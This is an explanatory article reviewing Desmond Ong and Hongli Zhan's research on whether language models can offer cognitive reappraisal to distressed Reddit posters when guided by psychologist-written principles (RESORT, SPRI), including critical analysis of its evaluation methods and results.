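# Desmond Ong's work on language models that offer guided cognitive reappraisal

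## Appraisal, reappraisal and the first test of language models, up to 2023

Desmond Ong is a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin who studies how people and machines reason about emotion. With Hongli Zhan, then a doctoral student in linguistics there, and four other colleagues, Ong investigated whether large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can help people in distress see their situation differently. In *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) claimed that even fairly small models can do this, and do it better than the human replies in the comparison, as long as the prompt contains principles written by psychologists.

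Psychologists call the technique cognitive reappraisal. It rests on a theory of emotion that is several decades older than the software.

### Appraisal theory

Appraisal theorists, among them Magda Arnold in 1960 and Richard Lazarus in 1966, argued that emotions come from how a person interprets an event, rather than directly from the event, as common sense suggests. This interpretation is called an appraisal. People can interpret the same event differently on many questions, such as who caused it, whether they can cope with it and whether it was fair. Each of these questions is an appraisal dimension.

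Zhan and colleagues explain the idea with two imaginary people who have each just had a breakup. Andy thinks it was his fault, and feels guilt or regret. Betty thinks her partner caused it and treated her unfairly, and she feels anger. The event is the same, but Andy and Betty hold different people responsible, and someone who knew only whom each of them blamed could make a decent guess at the emotion.

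Theorists broadly agree on this much but disagree about the list of questions. They also use different names for the same thing, and their predictions are mostly qualitative. Gerard Yeo and Ong (2024) tried to sort this out in *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) published in *Psychological Bulletin*. They combined 2,634 effect sizes from 309 studies and counted 47 distinct appraisal dimensions and 63 emotions. Of the links between appraisals and emotions that theorists had predicted, 75.0% were statistically significant, with an average correlation of 0.33 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). That is moderate to large by the standards of psychology, but a typical single appraisal still accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in an emotion. They also found many significant links that nobody had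 predicted, with a slightly weaker average correlation of 0.27.

The breakup example holds up well against the detailed figures, which Yeo and Ong, in *Supplementary Online Materials for Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions*, give for each pair of appraisal and emotion. A few of the correlations:

| Appraisal | Guilt | Anger | Anxiety | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am responsible for this | 0.41 | 0.05* | 0.16 | 0.14 |
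| Someone or something else is responsible | −0.01* | 0.37 | 0.05* | 0.11 |
| I can control what is happening | −0.05* | −0.12 | −0.32 | −0.27 |
| I can cope with this emotionally | −0.21 | −0.13* | −0.39 | −0.30 |

*Not statistically significant.

Guilt is associated with blaming oneself but not with blaming others, and anger with blaming others but not oneself. Anxiety depends much less on blame. It is lower in people who feel in control or able to cope, so a friend who tells an anxious person that nothing is their fault is probably addressing the wrong appraisal.

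These are averages over studies whose results differ considerably. In many of the studies, the same people rated both their appraisals and their emotions. A correlation between those ratings can't show which came first, because someone who already feels guilty may look for something to blame themselves for. Some dimensions also have very little data. Yeo and Ong had only two effect sizes for the link between anger and whether a situation fits one's personal values. The average was 0.09, which means very slightly more anger when the situation did fit. The 2024 team still made fit with personal values one of the six dimensions in their framework, RESORT.

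Forty-seven dimensions are too many for most practical purposes, so Yeo and Ong also drew up a condensed list of 24. They kept a dimension if it had a minimum of empirical support and researchers had studied it in more than one context, or in a general one. They dropped "closeness", for example, because it only makes sense for relationships. For each of the 24 they wrote a plain question with a nine-point scale. They selected the dimensions by comparing definitions and did not test statistically whether the 24 are distinct. Zhan, Ong and Junyi Jessy Li used this list in 2023, before the meta-analysis had come out in the journal.

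### What it means to change an appraisal

If an emotion comes from a person's appraisal of an event, then changing the appraisal should change the emotion, even though the event stays the same. Ford and Troy (2019) describe this process, called reappraisal, as people's attempts to reframe how they think about an emotional situation so that they feel better. People can do it alone or with someone else's help. In the breakup story, a friend called Carol reminds Andy that a relationship needs steady effort from both partners, and suggests to Betty that the breakup could be a chance to reflect and grow.

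Carol is doing two different things there. *The Psychological Science Accelerator's COVID-19 rapid-response dataset*, a record of studies that laboratories in many countries ran together during the pandemic, distinguishes reconstrual from repurposing. Reconstrual means changing one's understanding of the situation, as Andy does if he stops seeing himself as the sole cause. Repurposing means finding something good that could come of the situation, which is what Carol offers Betty. Betty can accept that and still think her ex was entirely to blame.

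The evidence that reappraisal works is decent, at least for how people say they feel. *Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) pooled 306 experimental comparisons of ways to regulate emotion. According to a table of its results in the textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation*, strategies that change how people think about a situation shifted reported feelings by 0.45 standard deviations in the intended direction and behaviour by 0.55, but had no significant effect on physiological measures. Some participants may have told the experimenters what the experimenters expected to hear, though the effect on behaviour is some evidence against this.

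In a trial with 21,644 people in many countries, a brief online training in reappraisal reduced negative emotions about COVID-19 and increased positive ones. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* describes this trial and presents a similar five-minute exercise of its own, in which users finish sentences such as "This isn't 100% my fault because..."

The evidence that reappraisal has lasting benefits is weaker. *Emotion-regulation strategies across psychopathology* (Aldao, Nolen-Hoeksema and Schweizer, 2010) combined 114 studies of how people habitually handle emotion and their symptoms of anxiety, depression, eating disorders and substance abuse. Habitual reappraisal had only a small to medium link with symptoms, while rumination, the habit of repeatedly going over one's troubles, had a large one. The link with reappraisal may also exist just because people with fewer symptoms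 find it easier to reappraise.

Zhan and colleagues justify the project by saying that long-term well-being takes emotional self-regulation, which a single empathic reply doesn't provide. This seems right, but a single reappraisal from a machine may fall short for much the same reason, since the person gets a new reading of one situation without necessarily learning to produce the next one. The COVID-19 training, by contrast, taught people to reappraise situations themselves.

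Still, reappraisal differs from comfort. A comforting reply to Andy acknowledges his pain but doesn't challenge his belief that he ruined everything. A reply that offers reappraisal should also be kind, but it has to challenge that belief. Language models were already good at comfort. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared GPT's answers to medical questions on a social media forum with those of physicians, and raters found GPT's more helpful and more empathic.

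The contrast with earlier "positive reframing" software is less clear. In 2022 Ziems and colleagues treated reframing as what computational linguists call style transfer, in which a program rewrites a negative message as a positive one, for example in a self-affirming manner. Such a program can make a gloomy sentence cheerful without any account of why the writer was gloomy. Other teams came closer to the approach of Zhan and colleagues. Maddela and colleagues collected unhelpful thoughts with better alternatives, sorted by the "cognitive distortions" that therapists look for, such as imagining the worst possible outcome. Sharma and colleagues trained a model to suggest reframes on similar principles. Both teams drew on cognitive behavioural therapy, which has roots in appraisal theory. Zhan and colleagues added the attempt to target named appraisal dimensions one at a time, and used judges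 with clinical training where others had used crowd workers.

### Can a model recognise an appraisal? The 2023 test

It makes sense to check whether a model can identify appraisals before asking it to change them. To test this, Zhan, Ong and Li (2023), in *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models*, built a dataset called CovidET-Appraisals from 241 posts on a Reddit forum for people who wanted support during the pandemic. Two linguistics students trained by the team answered the 24 questions about each writer, which took about half an hour per post. For each question, they gave a rating from 1 to 9, or "not mentioned", and explained their answer in a sentence or so.

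In one post, the writer has just heard that vaccinated people are still getting long COVID and wonders whether the pandemic will ever end. The annotation rates the writer's own responsibility at 1, other people's at 2, and circumstances beyond anyone's control at 9. The writer blames nobody, and the emotion is sadness.

Both students read 40 of the posts. Their ratings were 1.73 points apart on average, with a rank correlation of 0.50 (a measure of whether they put the posts in a similar order), so even trained readers agreed only moderately. For three of the dimensions (fairness, social norms and personal values), around 80% of the answers were "not mentioned", and the team left those out of the main analysis.

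The researchers then put the same questions to six models, with no worked examples in the prompt. ChatGPT, then GPT-3.5 Turbo, did best. Crowd workers hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored the written reasons without knowing which came from a human. The table below shows the main results for the students and the three best models, with the crowd workers' scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two figures in the students' row show how much the students agreed with each other.

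| | Average gap in ratings | Rank correlation | Reason is factual | Reason is relevant | Reason justifies the rating | Reason is useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student annotators | 1.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT | 1.69 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.35 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 3.27 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

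The other three models, all with freely available weights, had correlations of about zero.

In her or his dissertation three years later, *Towards Emotionally-Intelligent AI Systems*, 

Zhan (2026) sums up the result as ChatGPT performing on par with laypeople, and in some cases better. That fairly describes the scores for the written reasons, but the team only evaluated reasons in cases where all three models had come within a point of a student's rating, which were the easier cases for the models. ChatGPT's reasons were also twice as long as the students' and borrowed a bit more of the post's wording, and Zhan and colleagues think this may explain its lead on factuality and usefulness.

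"On par" overstates how well ChatGPT did on the ratings. Its average gap looks as small as the one between the two students, but posts from a single COVID-19 forum resemble each other, so a model can keep the gap small by giving the usual answer each time. A high correlation is harder to get by doing this, and ChatGPT's correlation was lower than the students', at 0.39 against 0.50.

A more serious limitation is that nobody asked the people who wrote the posts about their own appraisals. The students inferred those appraisals as readers, and ChatGPT came fairly close to their answers, but the data can't show whether either was right about the writers.

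### From reading to changing

Zhan presents the 2024 work as the natural next step, because models can already find negative appraisals and can now try to change them. This is a big step from identifying appraisals, where the post contains the evidence and the model's answer is a number that researchers can compare with a student's rating.

There is no set of correct answers for how to change an appraisal. The model has to work out which of a person's many appraisals is causing the distress, and then whether the person is mistaken. If Andy did wreck the relationship, telling him otherwise would be false comfort, and a better reply might turn to what he can still do about it. The person has to be able to believe the new appraisal, and the reply mustn't sound like a complaint that they have misunderstood their own life. Betty, for example, could reasonably be furious at being told that her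 breakup is an opportunity for growth.

Zhan and colleagues also consider offering reappraisals much more complex than identifying appraisals, and think that doing it well takes training in psychology. They hypothesized that existing models could do it if psychologists wrote down, for each appraisal dimension, what a good reply should do.

They call such a set of written principles a "constitution", a term from Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. In that method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles and is then trained on the results. The 2024 work puts the constitution in the prompt, without this training.

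## How RESORT guides a model, 2024

RESORT, short for "REappraisals for emotional SuppORT", consists of six constitutions, each about one appraisal dimension. Zhan and colleagues based it on posts from four Reddit forums, on anxiety, anger, parenting and COVID-19, where people had asked for support.

### The six constitutions

| Dimension | Question about the person | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
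| Self-responsibility | Do they think they caused the situation? | Reassure them if they worry about things they aren't responsible for. If they did something wrong and don't feel responsible, kindly ask them to consider their part. |
| Problem-focused coping | Do they think they can cope with the consequences? | Ask which parts they can control, break those into steps like a to-do list, and suggest help from friends and family. |
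| Attentional activity | Do they think the situation needs more of their attention? | Ask whether it is worth their attention. If it isn't, point them to other important things. Suggest something easier and less stressful to tackle. |
| Emotion-focused coping | Do they think they can cope emotionally? | Ask what is upsetting them. Encourage them to control negative feelings and avoid whatever triggers them. |
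| Self-controllable | Do they think they can control what is happening? | Judge from outside whether they can, and tell them. Suggest facing the problem, getting help, or taking a break and looking again. |
| Consistency with internal values | Do they think the situation fits their personal values? | Acknowledge their values, explain that people's values can conflict, and encourage them to take other people's perspectives. |

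The constitutions are two to seven sentences long and read more like notes to a colleague than a clinical manual. The one on problem-focused coping starts by instructing the model, switches to addressing the distressed person, and ends with "repeat the process!"

It isn't entirely clear who wrote RESORT's texts. The 2024 paper credits unnamed "expert psychologists". In *SPRI*, Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025) described the writers as clinical psychologists with doctoral degrees. A project page at Seoul National University credits the design of RESORT to the team of Yoon Kyung Lee, a co-author who was then a visiting researcher in Texas, but doesn't name the writers. Their identity matters because the case for RESORT rests on their expertise.

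On their conference poster, Zhan and colleagues start with the 24 appraisals of the 2023 test and then present these six, "chosen to maximize coverage". They give no figures for that coverage, and there is some reason to doubt it. Three of the six concern whether the person can handle things, which suits anxiety well. None covers whether someone else is to blame or whether the situation is fair, although these appraisals are behind Betty's anger and one of the four forums is about anger. A model using RESORT would have to address her anger indirectly, by asking about her own responsibility or her ex-partner's point of view. The six do include fit with personal values, although few posts in the 2023 test had mentioned it. The posts in that test were all about COVID-19, so personal values may come up more often on the other forums.

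### Blame in both directions

Under the self-responsibility constitution, the model may try to lower or raise a person's sense of responsibility, depending on the situation. It should tell someone who feels guilty about a natural disaster, or about something that hasn't happened yet, that they are less responsible than they think. If someone was rude or violent and feels no responsibility, the model should "kindly but objectively" encourage them to look at the situation from the other person's side and consider what they could be responsible for.

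Tools for emotional support rarely ask people to accept blame. Self-blame tends to go with guilt, so a person who takes this advice may well feel worse at first. But without this advice, the model would be instructed to tell everyone that nothing was their fault.

The constitution in the prompt covers people who caused harm but don't feel responsible. It leaves out those who already know they caused harm, which would include Andy if the breakup really was his fault. Zhan and colleagues say only in their explanation of the constitution that such a person should take responsibility and decide how to handle the situation.

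The model also has to decide who is at fault, and it has only one side of the story.

### Two ways of prompting

With individual guided reappraisal, the model writes a separate reply for each dimension:

`r_d = M(P + p_reappraise + C_d)`

Here P is the person's post, and p_reappraise is a one-sentence request to help "the narrator of the text reappraise the situation". C_d is the constitution for dimension d, where d is a number from 1 to 6. The plus signs join the texts in order into a single prompt. M is the language model and r_d is its reply. Without C_d, the formula describes the plain prompt, so comparing the two shows what the constitution adds.

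Zhan and colleagues illustrate this with a post from someone whose brother wants them to stay away from an unvaccinated friend, because his children are too young for the vaccine. A reply aimed at emotion-focused coping suggests ways "to reduce negative emotions", then ways to "control" feelings, and then ways "to avoid upsetting situations", such as calling the friend on video. The constitution lists the same three things in the same order and in nearly the same words, so the model has filled in a template with details that fit the post.

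This approach produces six replies to one post, and RESORT has no rule for choosing among them. That is fine for an experiment but awkward for the person who wrote the post.

With iterative guided refinement, the person gets one reply. The model writes it for the first dimension with the formula above, then revises it for each of the other five:

`r_d = M(P + r_(d-1) + C_d + p_refine)`

The new symbols are r_(d-1), which is the reply from the previous step, and p_refine, which is a request to revise that reply so that it also takes account of the new constitution. The procedure goes as follows:

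1. The model receives the post, the request and the constitution for dimension 1, and writes r_1.
2. The program resets the model, so that it keeps nothing from the first step.
3. The model receives the post, r_1, the constitution for dimension 2 and the request to revise, and writes r_2.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for the remaining dimensions. The person would see only r_6.

After each reset, the model no longer has the earlier constitutions. Any changes it made for dimension 1 remain only in the wording of the draft, and they have to last through five revisions. The prompt therefore asks the model to revise "while minimally modifying the original response".

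The drawback is that the constitutions make replies longer, even though every prompt asked for a reply that was "concise and brief". With the constitutions, GPT-4 Turbo's replies averaged about 121 tokens (words or parts of words) under individual guided reappraisal and 150 under iterative guided refinement. Replies from Llama 2, a smaller model from Meta, averaged 244 and 322.

The self-refine baseline helps separate the effect of the principles from the effect of repeated revision. Zhan and colleagues explain in *SPRI* that the model in this condition gets the same feedback six times, asking it to help the narrator reappraise the situation better.

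### Rating the appraisal first

The 2024 team wasn't sure that a model would work out how a person sees the situation before trying to change it. They therefore added an optional step to both strategies, using the kind of question from the 2023 test:

`appraisal_d = M(P + p_appraise_d)`

Given the prompt p_appraise_d for self-responsibility, the model rates how responsible the narrator thought they were for causing the situation and gives a reason. It answers "NA" if the post doesn't address the question. The result, appraisal_d, goes into the next prompt.

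In individual guided reappraisal, the model then writes its reply "based on the analysis above" and the constitution, for a total of two calls per dimension. In Zhan and colleagues' pseudocode for iterative guided refinement, the model makes three calls per dimension. It rates the appraisal, writes or revises the reply in light of the rating, and then revises it again using the constitution. With six dimensions, one finished reply takes 18 calls.

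The extra step should help most with self-responsibility, since the right advice depends partly on how responsible the person already feels. But it doesn't show whether that feeling is justified. The ratings may also be wrong, since in 2023 ChatGPT's ratings only loosely matched those of the student readers.

An answer of "NA" doesn't stop the process either. In one case, a parent asked whether to tell the other children at a day camp about their son's Asperger's. The post contained no self-blame, but the reply had to address self-responsibility. It began with the unnecessary reassurance that there was "no need to reassess your level of responsibility", then gave sensible advice about the camp.

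### An example: anxiety that got worse in therapy

Zhan and colleagues print several replies to the same post, whose writer has been in therapy twice a week for almost two years. The more the writer realises how chaotic their childhood was, the more anxious they get. They ask whether anyone can relate, and wonder if they are doing therapy "all wrong". The team says it aimed to change the person's view of how much attention the situation needs, which is the attentional activity dimension.

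GPT-4 Turbo's self-refine reply is three sentences long. It describes heightened anxiety as often a sign of progress, "not a mistake", and suggests discussing it with the therapist. The guided reply, from iterative guided refinement with the constitutions, makes both of these points and adds a good deal of advice. The team doesn't show the intermediate drafts, but the wording makes most of the additions easy to trace:

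| Advice in the guided reply | Likely source |
|---|---|
| You are "not to blame" for your childhood | Self-responsibility |
| Consider whether the topics that cause anxiety "deserve your energy", and if not, turn to more manageable ones | Attentional activity |
| Find what you can control and break it into steps | Problem-focused coping, perhaps also self-controllable |
| Seek support from loved ones and celebrate each step | Problem-focused coping |
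| Keep revisiting your strategy | Problem-focused coping |

Problem-focused coping has the longest constitution and takes up the most space in the reply. The reply doesn't visibly reflect consistency with internal values, which is reasonable because the post doesn't describe a conflict of values. So the model can sometimes leave an irrelevant constitution unused.

The guided reply follows the principles much more closely, but it isn't obviously the better answer. The writer was worried about being bad at therapy and never said they blamed themselves for their childhood. The self-refine reply addresses the worry about therapy more directly. When the team added the appraisal step, the guided reply addressed it too, with the reassurance that the anxiety was "not indicative of doing therapy wrong". That is how the step should work, though one example is weak evidence that it usually does.

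In the reference response, a psychology PhD student on the team takes the worry more seriously. The student asks whether the writer has told the therapist what they want, and suggests that it may be time to find a new one. None of the model's replies suggests changing therapists. But the student also assumes that the writer has lost hope in the current therapist, which the writer doesn't say in the post.

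### Limits of the design

RESORT uses the same six constitutions for everyone. In *SPRI*, Zhan and colleagues object to predefined principles because they tend to be too generic to fit each request. RESORT is less rigid than this suggests, since several constitutions contain conditions such as "if the narrator feels overwhelmed". But it has no condition for people who would do better without a reappraisal. Ford and Troy argue in *Reappraisal Reconsidered* that people often can't reappraise successfully, and that feeling better isn't always useful even when they can. For example, someone who learns to feel fine about a bad job may stay in it. The 2024 team also expects suitable reappraisals to differ between cultures, and it worked with posts in English and with European and American psychologists.

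Another limit is that the model replies only once, without asking the person anything first. The constitutions sometimes seem written for a conversation. One tells the model to ask what is upsetting the person, and another to have them re-evaluate the situation after finishing their tasks, but the person has no chance to answer or report back. One parent wrote that a paediatrician had referred their one-year-old to early intervention services. The reply suggested "scheduling the first appointment" as a manageable step, and one of the psychologists who evaluated the replies called this inconsiderate, because the parent might already have done it. The model could have avoided this problem by first asking whether they had. Zhan and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

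The advice to avoid triggers is more worrying. Under the constitution for emotion-focused coping, the model should encourage people to avoid "situations, individuals, objects, or memories" that upset them. For anxious people, this is often the opposite of what treatment tries to achieve. According to the review *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, avoidance is a central cause of impairment across anxiety conditions, including obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. Reducing it is a necessary part of exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear. Persistent avoidance also commonly keeps fear and anxiety going, according to *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli*. MindWell's self-help page *facing your fears* recommends facing fears in small steps, such as first practising a presentation in front of a friend.

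A quarter of the 400 posts in the study came from the anxiety forum, so this case is not rare. In the therapy example, the suggestion to turn away from topics that cause anxiety could lead the writer to avoid the memories that the therapy is about. The problem extends beyond anxiety. One writer on the anger forum already stayed away from their family to prevent arguments, and hated how distant they were becoming. Following the constitution literally would encourage more avoidance.

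Some avoidance is healthy. The editorial *Avoidance* describes good coping as a balance between avoiding and approaching things, and warns that too little avoidance can also do harm, for instance in depression. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a review of avoidance in psychosomatic medicine, describes avoidance as highly specific to the patient and the disease. A single post of about 160 tokens gives a model little information for judging how much avoidance is too much for the person who wrote it.

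The psychologists seem to have intended more balanced guidance than they put in the prompt. In Zhan and colleagues' paper, the stated goal for emotion-focused coping is to consider "confronting or avoiding" triggers, but the constitution for that dimension only mentions avoiding them. The model gets only that constitution when it writes a separate reply for the dimension. Iterative guided refinement may bring the idea of confronting triggers back in, because the self-controllable constitution mentions facing a situation directly.

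## What clinical psychologists found, and a 2025 retest with newer models

Despite these gaps, psychologists rated replies written with the constitutions much higher than replies written without them. The significance of this difference depends a good deal on how they rated the replies.

### The test

Zhan and colleagues ran three models on the 400 posts from the four forums: OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (parameters are a rough measure of a model's size), and Mistral 7B, which is about half as big. Anyone can download Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and run them privately, which is an advantage when the messages are about someone's mental health.

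The psychologists read only a sample of the model replies, 184 across 22 posts. The team mixed in 20 reference responses, all written by the same PhD student, and 21 Reddit comments, each the most upvoted under its post. Even the most upvoted comment could have had little support, because two upvotes were enough to qualify and Reddit gives every comment its first one automatically.

The team recruited four raters, whom it calls clinical psychologists, through the freelance site Upwork. All had a master's degree or doctorate in psychology, with expertise in clinical psychology and peer support. They passed a qualification round and practised on replies the team had already marked.

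For each reply, a rater saw the post, one appraisal dimension and the constitution for that dimension. The rater then gave a constitution score from 1 to 10 and an empathy score from 1 to 5, and judged whether the reply suggested anything harmful and whether it was consistent with the facts in the post.

Two psychologists rated each reply and agreed moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.45 for the constitution score and 0.40 for empathy. Such values aren't unusual for judgements of this kind. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts rated supportive conversations on 21 questions, and alpha ranged from 0.29 to 0.78, with a median of 0.55. Most ratings for harm and factual consistency were favourable, so the 2024 team used Randolph's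 kappa, which handles lopsided data better, and got 0.82 for harm and 0.54 for factual consistency.

### What the psychologists preferred

The table gives the average ratings for the main conditions, with "individual" and "iterative" for the two ways of prompting.

| | Plain prompt | Self-refine | Constitutions, individual | Constitutions, iterative | Constitutions and appraisal step, iterative |
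|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constitution score (1–10)** | | | | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.88 | 2.69 | 7.31 | 7.81 | 8.31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.25 | 4.31 | 7.81 | 7.81 | 6.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.36 | 4.14 | 6.50 | 7.43 | 5.71 |
| **Empathy (1–5)** | | | | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.31 | 2.56 | 3.81 | 3.88 | 4.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.88 | 2.88 | 3.75 | 4.12 | 3.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.86 | 2.64 | 3.43 | 3.71 | 3.14 |

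The student's reference responses averaged 5.79 on the constitution score and 3.79 on empathy, while the Reddit comments averaged 2.75 and 2.00. So even Mistral, when given the constitutions, scored higher than the student on the constitution measure and about the same on empathy.

Rating the appraisal first gave GPT-4 Turbo the best scores in the study. Under iterative guided refinement, though, it lowered each smaller model's constitution score by more than a point, perhaps because a small model has more chances to go wrong in 18 calls than in six.

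The psychologists rated the model replies harmful about 2% of the time (seven of 368 ratings), compared with 38.6% for the Reddit comments. Two of the seven ratings were for replies written with constitutions and five were for replies written without them, which is too few to show whether the constitutions made the models safer.

Raters also applied the label "harmful" broadly. One reply to a person who was anxious and couldn't sleep described taking CBD, a cannabis extract, with coffee, and a rater objected to the mix of substances. But a rater objected to a reply to a student with gaming rage because it didn't suggest professional help, and to another reply because its lack of comforting words could be distressing. Some of the Reddit comments may have counted as harmful just because they were curt or incomplete.

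Zhan and colleagues sorted the complaints in the raters' explanations of their scores. Replies lost points on the constitution score for giving vague advice, lacking concrete steps, or missing the target dimension, and on empathy for being blunt or not acknowledging the person's feelings. One man wanted to find a group for new parents and was tired of searching through neglected web pages. The model gave him a seven-step plan that included searching social media, but it never mentioned his frustration.

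The factual errors were mostly unfounded assumptions and misread context. For example, a model recommended professional help to someone in Munich who had already written to several psychiatrists and heard back from only one, who had no time for new patients. The constitutions didn't reliably prevent such mistakes, and Mistral's replies were slightly less consistent with the posts with the constitutions than without them.

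### How much the scores mean

The constitution score has a serious flaw as a measure of good reappraisal. It rates replies against a text that only the guided models had in their prompts, so those models should score higher. Zhan and colleagues describe the score as a direct test of whether a model follows instructions. It does show that small models can follow fairly loose psychological advice, which wasn't obvious in advance.

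The plain prompt didn't specify which dimension the raters would look at, so a reply could address another dimension with a sensible new way of seeing the situation and still get a low score. For example, a vaccinated student asked whether the Delta variant would make things as bad as they had been in 2020. One reply said no and blamed any future trouble on people who avoided vaccination. The student had asked for a prediction, but a rater complained that the reply didn't assess how much control the student had over the situation, which was the dimension being rated.

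The team tried to stop models from scoring well by parroting the standards. When a rater asked about replies that did this and ignored the post, the team answered that a good reply had to meet the standards in the context of the post. This may not always have worked. The published rating form shows the reply to the parent of the boy with Asperger's, with its needless reassurance about responsibility. Whoever filled in the explanation on the form praised the reply because it "addressed the standards regardless".

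The significance tests are also of limited use to someone deciding whether to use RESORT, because they compare the guided replies with self-refine rather than with the plain prompt. Self-refine did worse than the plain prompt for all three models on both measures. Without principles to follow, repeated revision mostly made the replies shorter (GPT-4 Turbo's average fell from 81 tokens to 55). With the constitutions and iterative refinement, Llama 2 scored 3.50 points higher than with self-refine, but only 1.56 points higher than with the plain prompt. Its empathy score was already 3.88 with the plain prompt, so guidance added only 0.24.

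The sample is also small. The 184 replies cover 24 combinations of three models and eight methods, so each combination has only seven or eight replies. The team sampled them in sets, with the same model answering the same post using all eight methods. This is a good way to compare methods, but there were only 23 sets spread over 22 posts, so the three models were almost always answering different people. Zhan and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 and Mistral perform comparably to GPT-4 Turbo. They may well be right, but Llama 2 may also have had easier posts, which would help explain its high score with the plain prompt.

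The comparison with humans is even weaker, because one PhD student wrote all the reference responses. The guided models followed RESORT better than this student did, but that is very little evidence of how they compare with experienced therapists, who would usually talk with the person before offering a new view of their life.

The empathy scores are better evidence, since that question didn't refer to the constitutions. With iterative guided refinement, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 3.31 to 3.88 and Mistral's from 2.86 to 3.71, both sizeable gains on a five-point scale. The guided replies were much longer, which could explain part of the increase. But length can't explain all of it, because Llama 2's replies almost doubled in length and their scores rose only a little.

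It's also doubtful that the psychologists' principles explain GPT-4 Turbo's empathy scores. When the model revised its reply using only its own ratings of the person's appraisals, without the constitutions, it scored 4.06 on empathy, slightly higher than with the constitutions alone. Mistral didn't benefit in this way from the appraisal step (2.57 with iterative refinement). The best evidence that expert-written principles make replies warmer comes from seven replies by the smallest model in the study.

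Zhan and colleagues suggest that the models may also have done well because raters like common, generic phrases. The models' replies contained more of these than the human ones, as measured by how easily another language model could predict the text. Several of the same researchers, including Ong, followed this up in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). They labelled each phrase in a set of supportive replies by its function, such as paraphrasing, validating feelings or giving advice. One template fitted 83% to 90% of the replies from three models, but only 40% of those by people with a background in psychology. It starts with paraphrasing and validating, then moves between advice, information and reassurance. Raters still found the models' replies more empathic, giving them average scores of 4.14 to 4.20, against 3.71 for the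 human replies.

A formula can seem warm on first reading and grow tiresome by the tenth. The psychologists rated one reply at a time, so the test could not detect this.

### GPT-4 as a judge

Collecting ratings from psychologists is slow and expensive, so the 2024 team also tried GPT-4 as a judge. For each rating, they gave the model a post, a reply, one criterion and instructions adapted from those for the human raters, but no worked examples. GPT-4 rated all the replies, including those no psychologist had read.

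GPT-4 ranked the replies that both had rated in roughly the same order as the psychologists did. Its rank correlation with them was 0.51 for the constitution score, the same as the psychologists' correlation with each other, and 0.44 for empathy. But alpha was only 0.21 and 0.31, respectively. Alpha also depends on how high the ratings are, and GPT-4's were much higher. It gave GPT-4 Turbo's plain replies an average of 7.52, while the psychologists gave the sample they rated an average of 3.88.

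Even the lowest scores were high, which left little room for improvement. The constitutions with iterative refinement raised GPT-4 Turbo's constitution score by 0.84 points in GPT-4's ratings, compared with 3.93 points in the psychologists' ratings. The empathy gain almost disappeared in GPT-4's ratings, where GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 3.94 to 3.98 and Mistral's fell from 3.85 to 3.63.

This is a problem because empathy was the best evidence in favour of the constitutions. GPT-4 may have been a poor judge of empathy, and its prompt confusingly asked for a rating from 1 to 5 but described 10 as the most empathetic. Or the psychologists' small sample may have exaggerated the gain. More ratings by psychologists would settle the question.

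Later studies found similar leniency in newer models. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) compared how four models and three experts trained in psychiatry rated replies to 1,000 counselling conversations. The models systematically gave higher marks than the experts. Their ratings were reliable for guidance and useful information, but less so for empathy. Kumar and colleagues were more optimistic, finding that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Agreement tended to be poor on questions where the experts also disagreed among themselves, such as whether a reply showed an understanding of the person's feelings. A model can probably stand in for a psychologist on some questions, but someone has to check which ones.

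### SPRI: letting the model write the principles

In 2025 Zhan returned to reappraisal with Li and three researchers at IBM, without Ong. Expert principles take time to write. With SPRI, short for Situated-Principles, a model writes its own for each post:

1. The model reads the post and drafts principles for a good reply. It can also get one or more existing principles as examples, called seeds.
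2. A second model, the critic, comments on the draft and rates its usefulness from 1 to 5.
3. The first model revises the principles until the critic gives them at least a 4, or until it reaches the limit of four rounds.
4. The first model writes a reply based on the final principles. The critic rates how well the reply follows them, and the first model revises it in the same way.

The critic doesn't have to be the stronger of the two models. In the reappraisal test, a finished reply took 4.3 to 6 model calls on average, about as many as iterative guided refinement with RESORT.

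Zhan and colleagues used four newer models to test SPRI on the 30 posts for which they had psychologists' ratings from 2024. GPT-4 was the only judge of the new replies; no psychologist rated them. Each cell below gives the constitution score, then the empathy score.

| | Plain prompt | SPRI, no seed | SPRI, one expert constitution as seed | Expert constitutions, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
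| GPT-4o mini | 7.90 / 4.50 | 7.67 / 4.73 | 8.00 / 4.73 | 8.67 / 4.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.77 / 4.43 | 7.77 / 4.73 | 8.17 / 4.77 | 8.53 / 4.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.10 / 3.90 | 7.73 / 4.30 | 7.90 / 4.47 | 8.33 / 4.30 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.53 / 4.50 | 7.60 / 4.67 | 8.03 / 4.77 | 8.17 / 4.07 |

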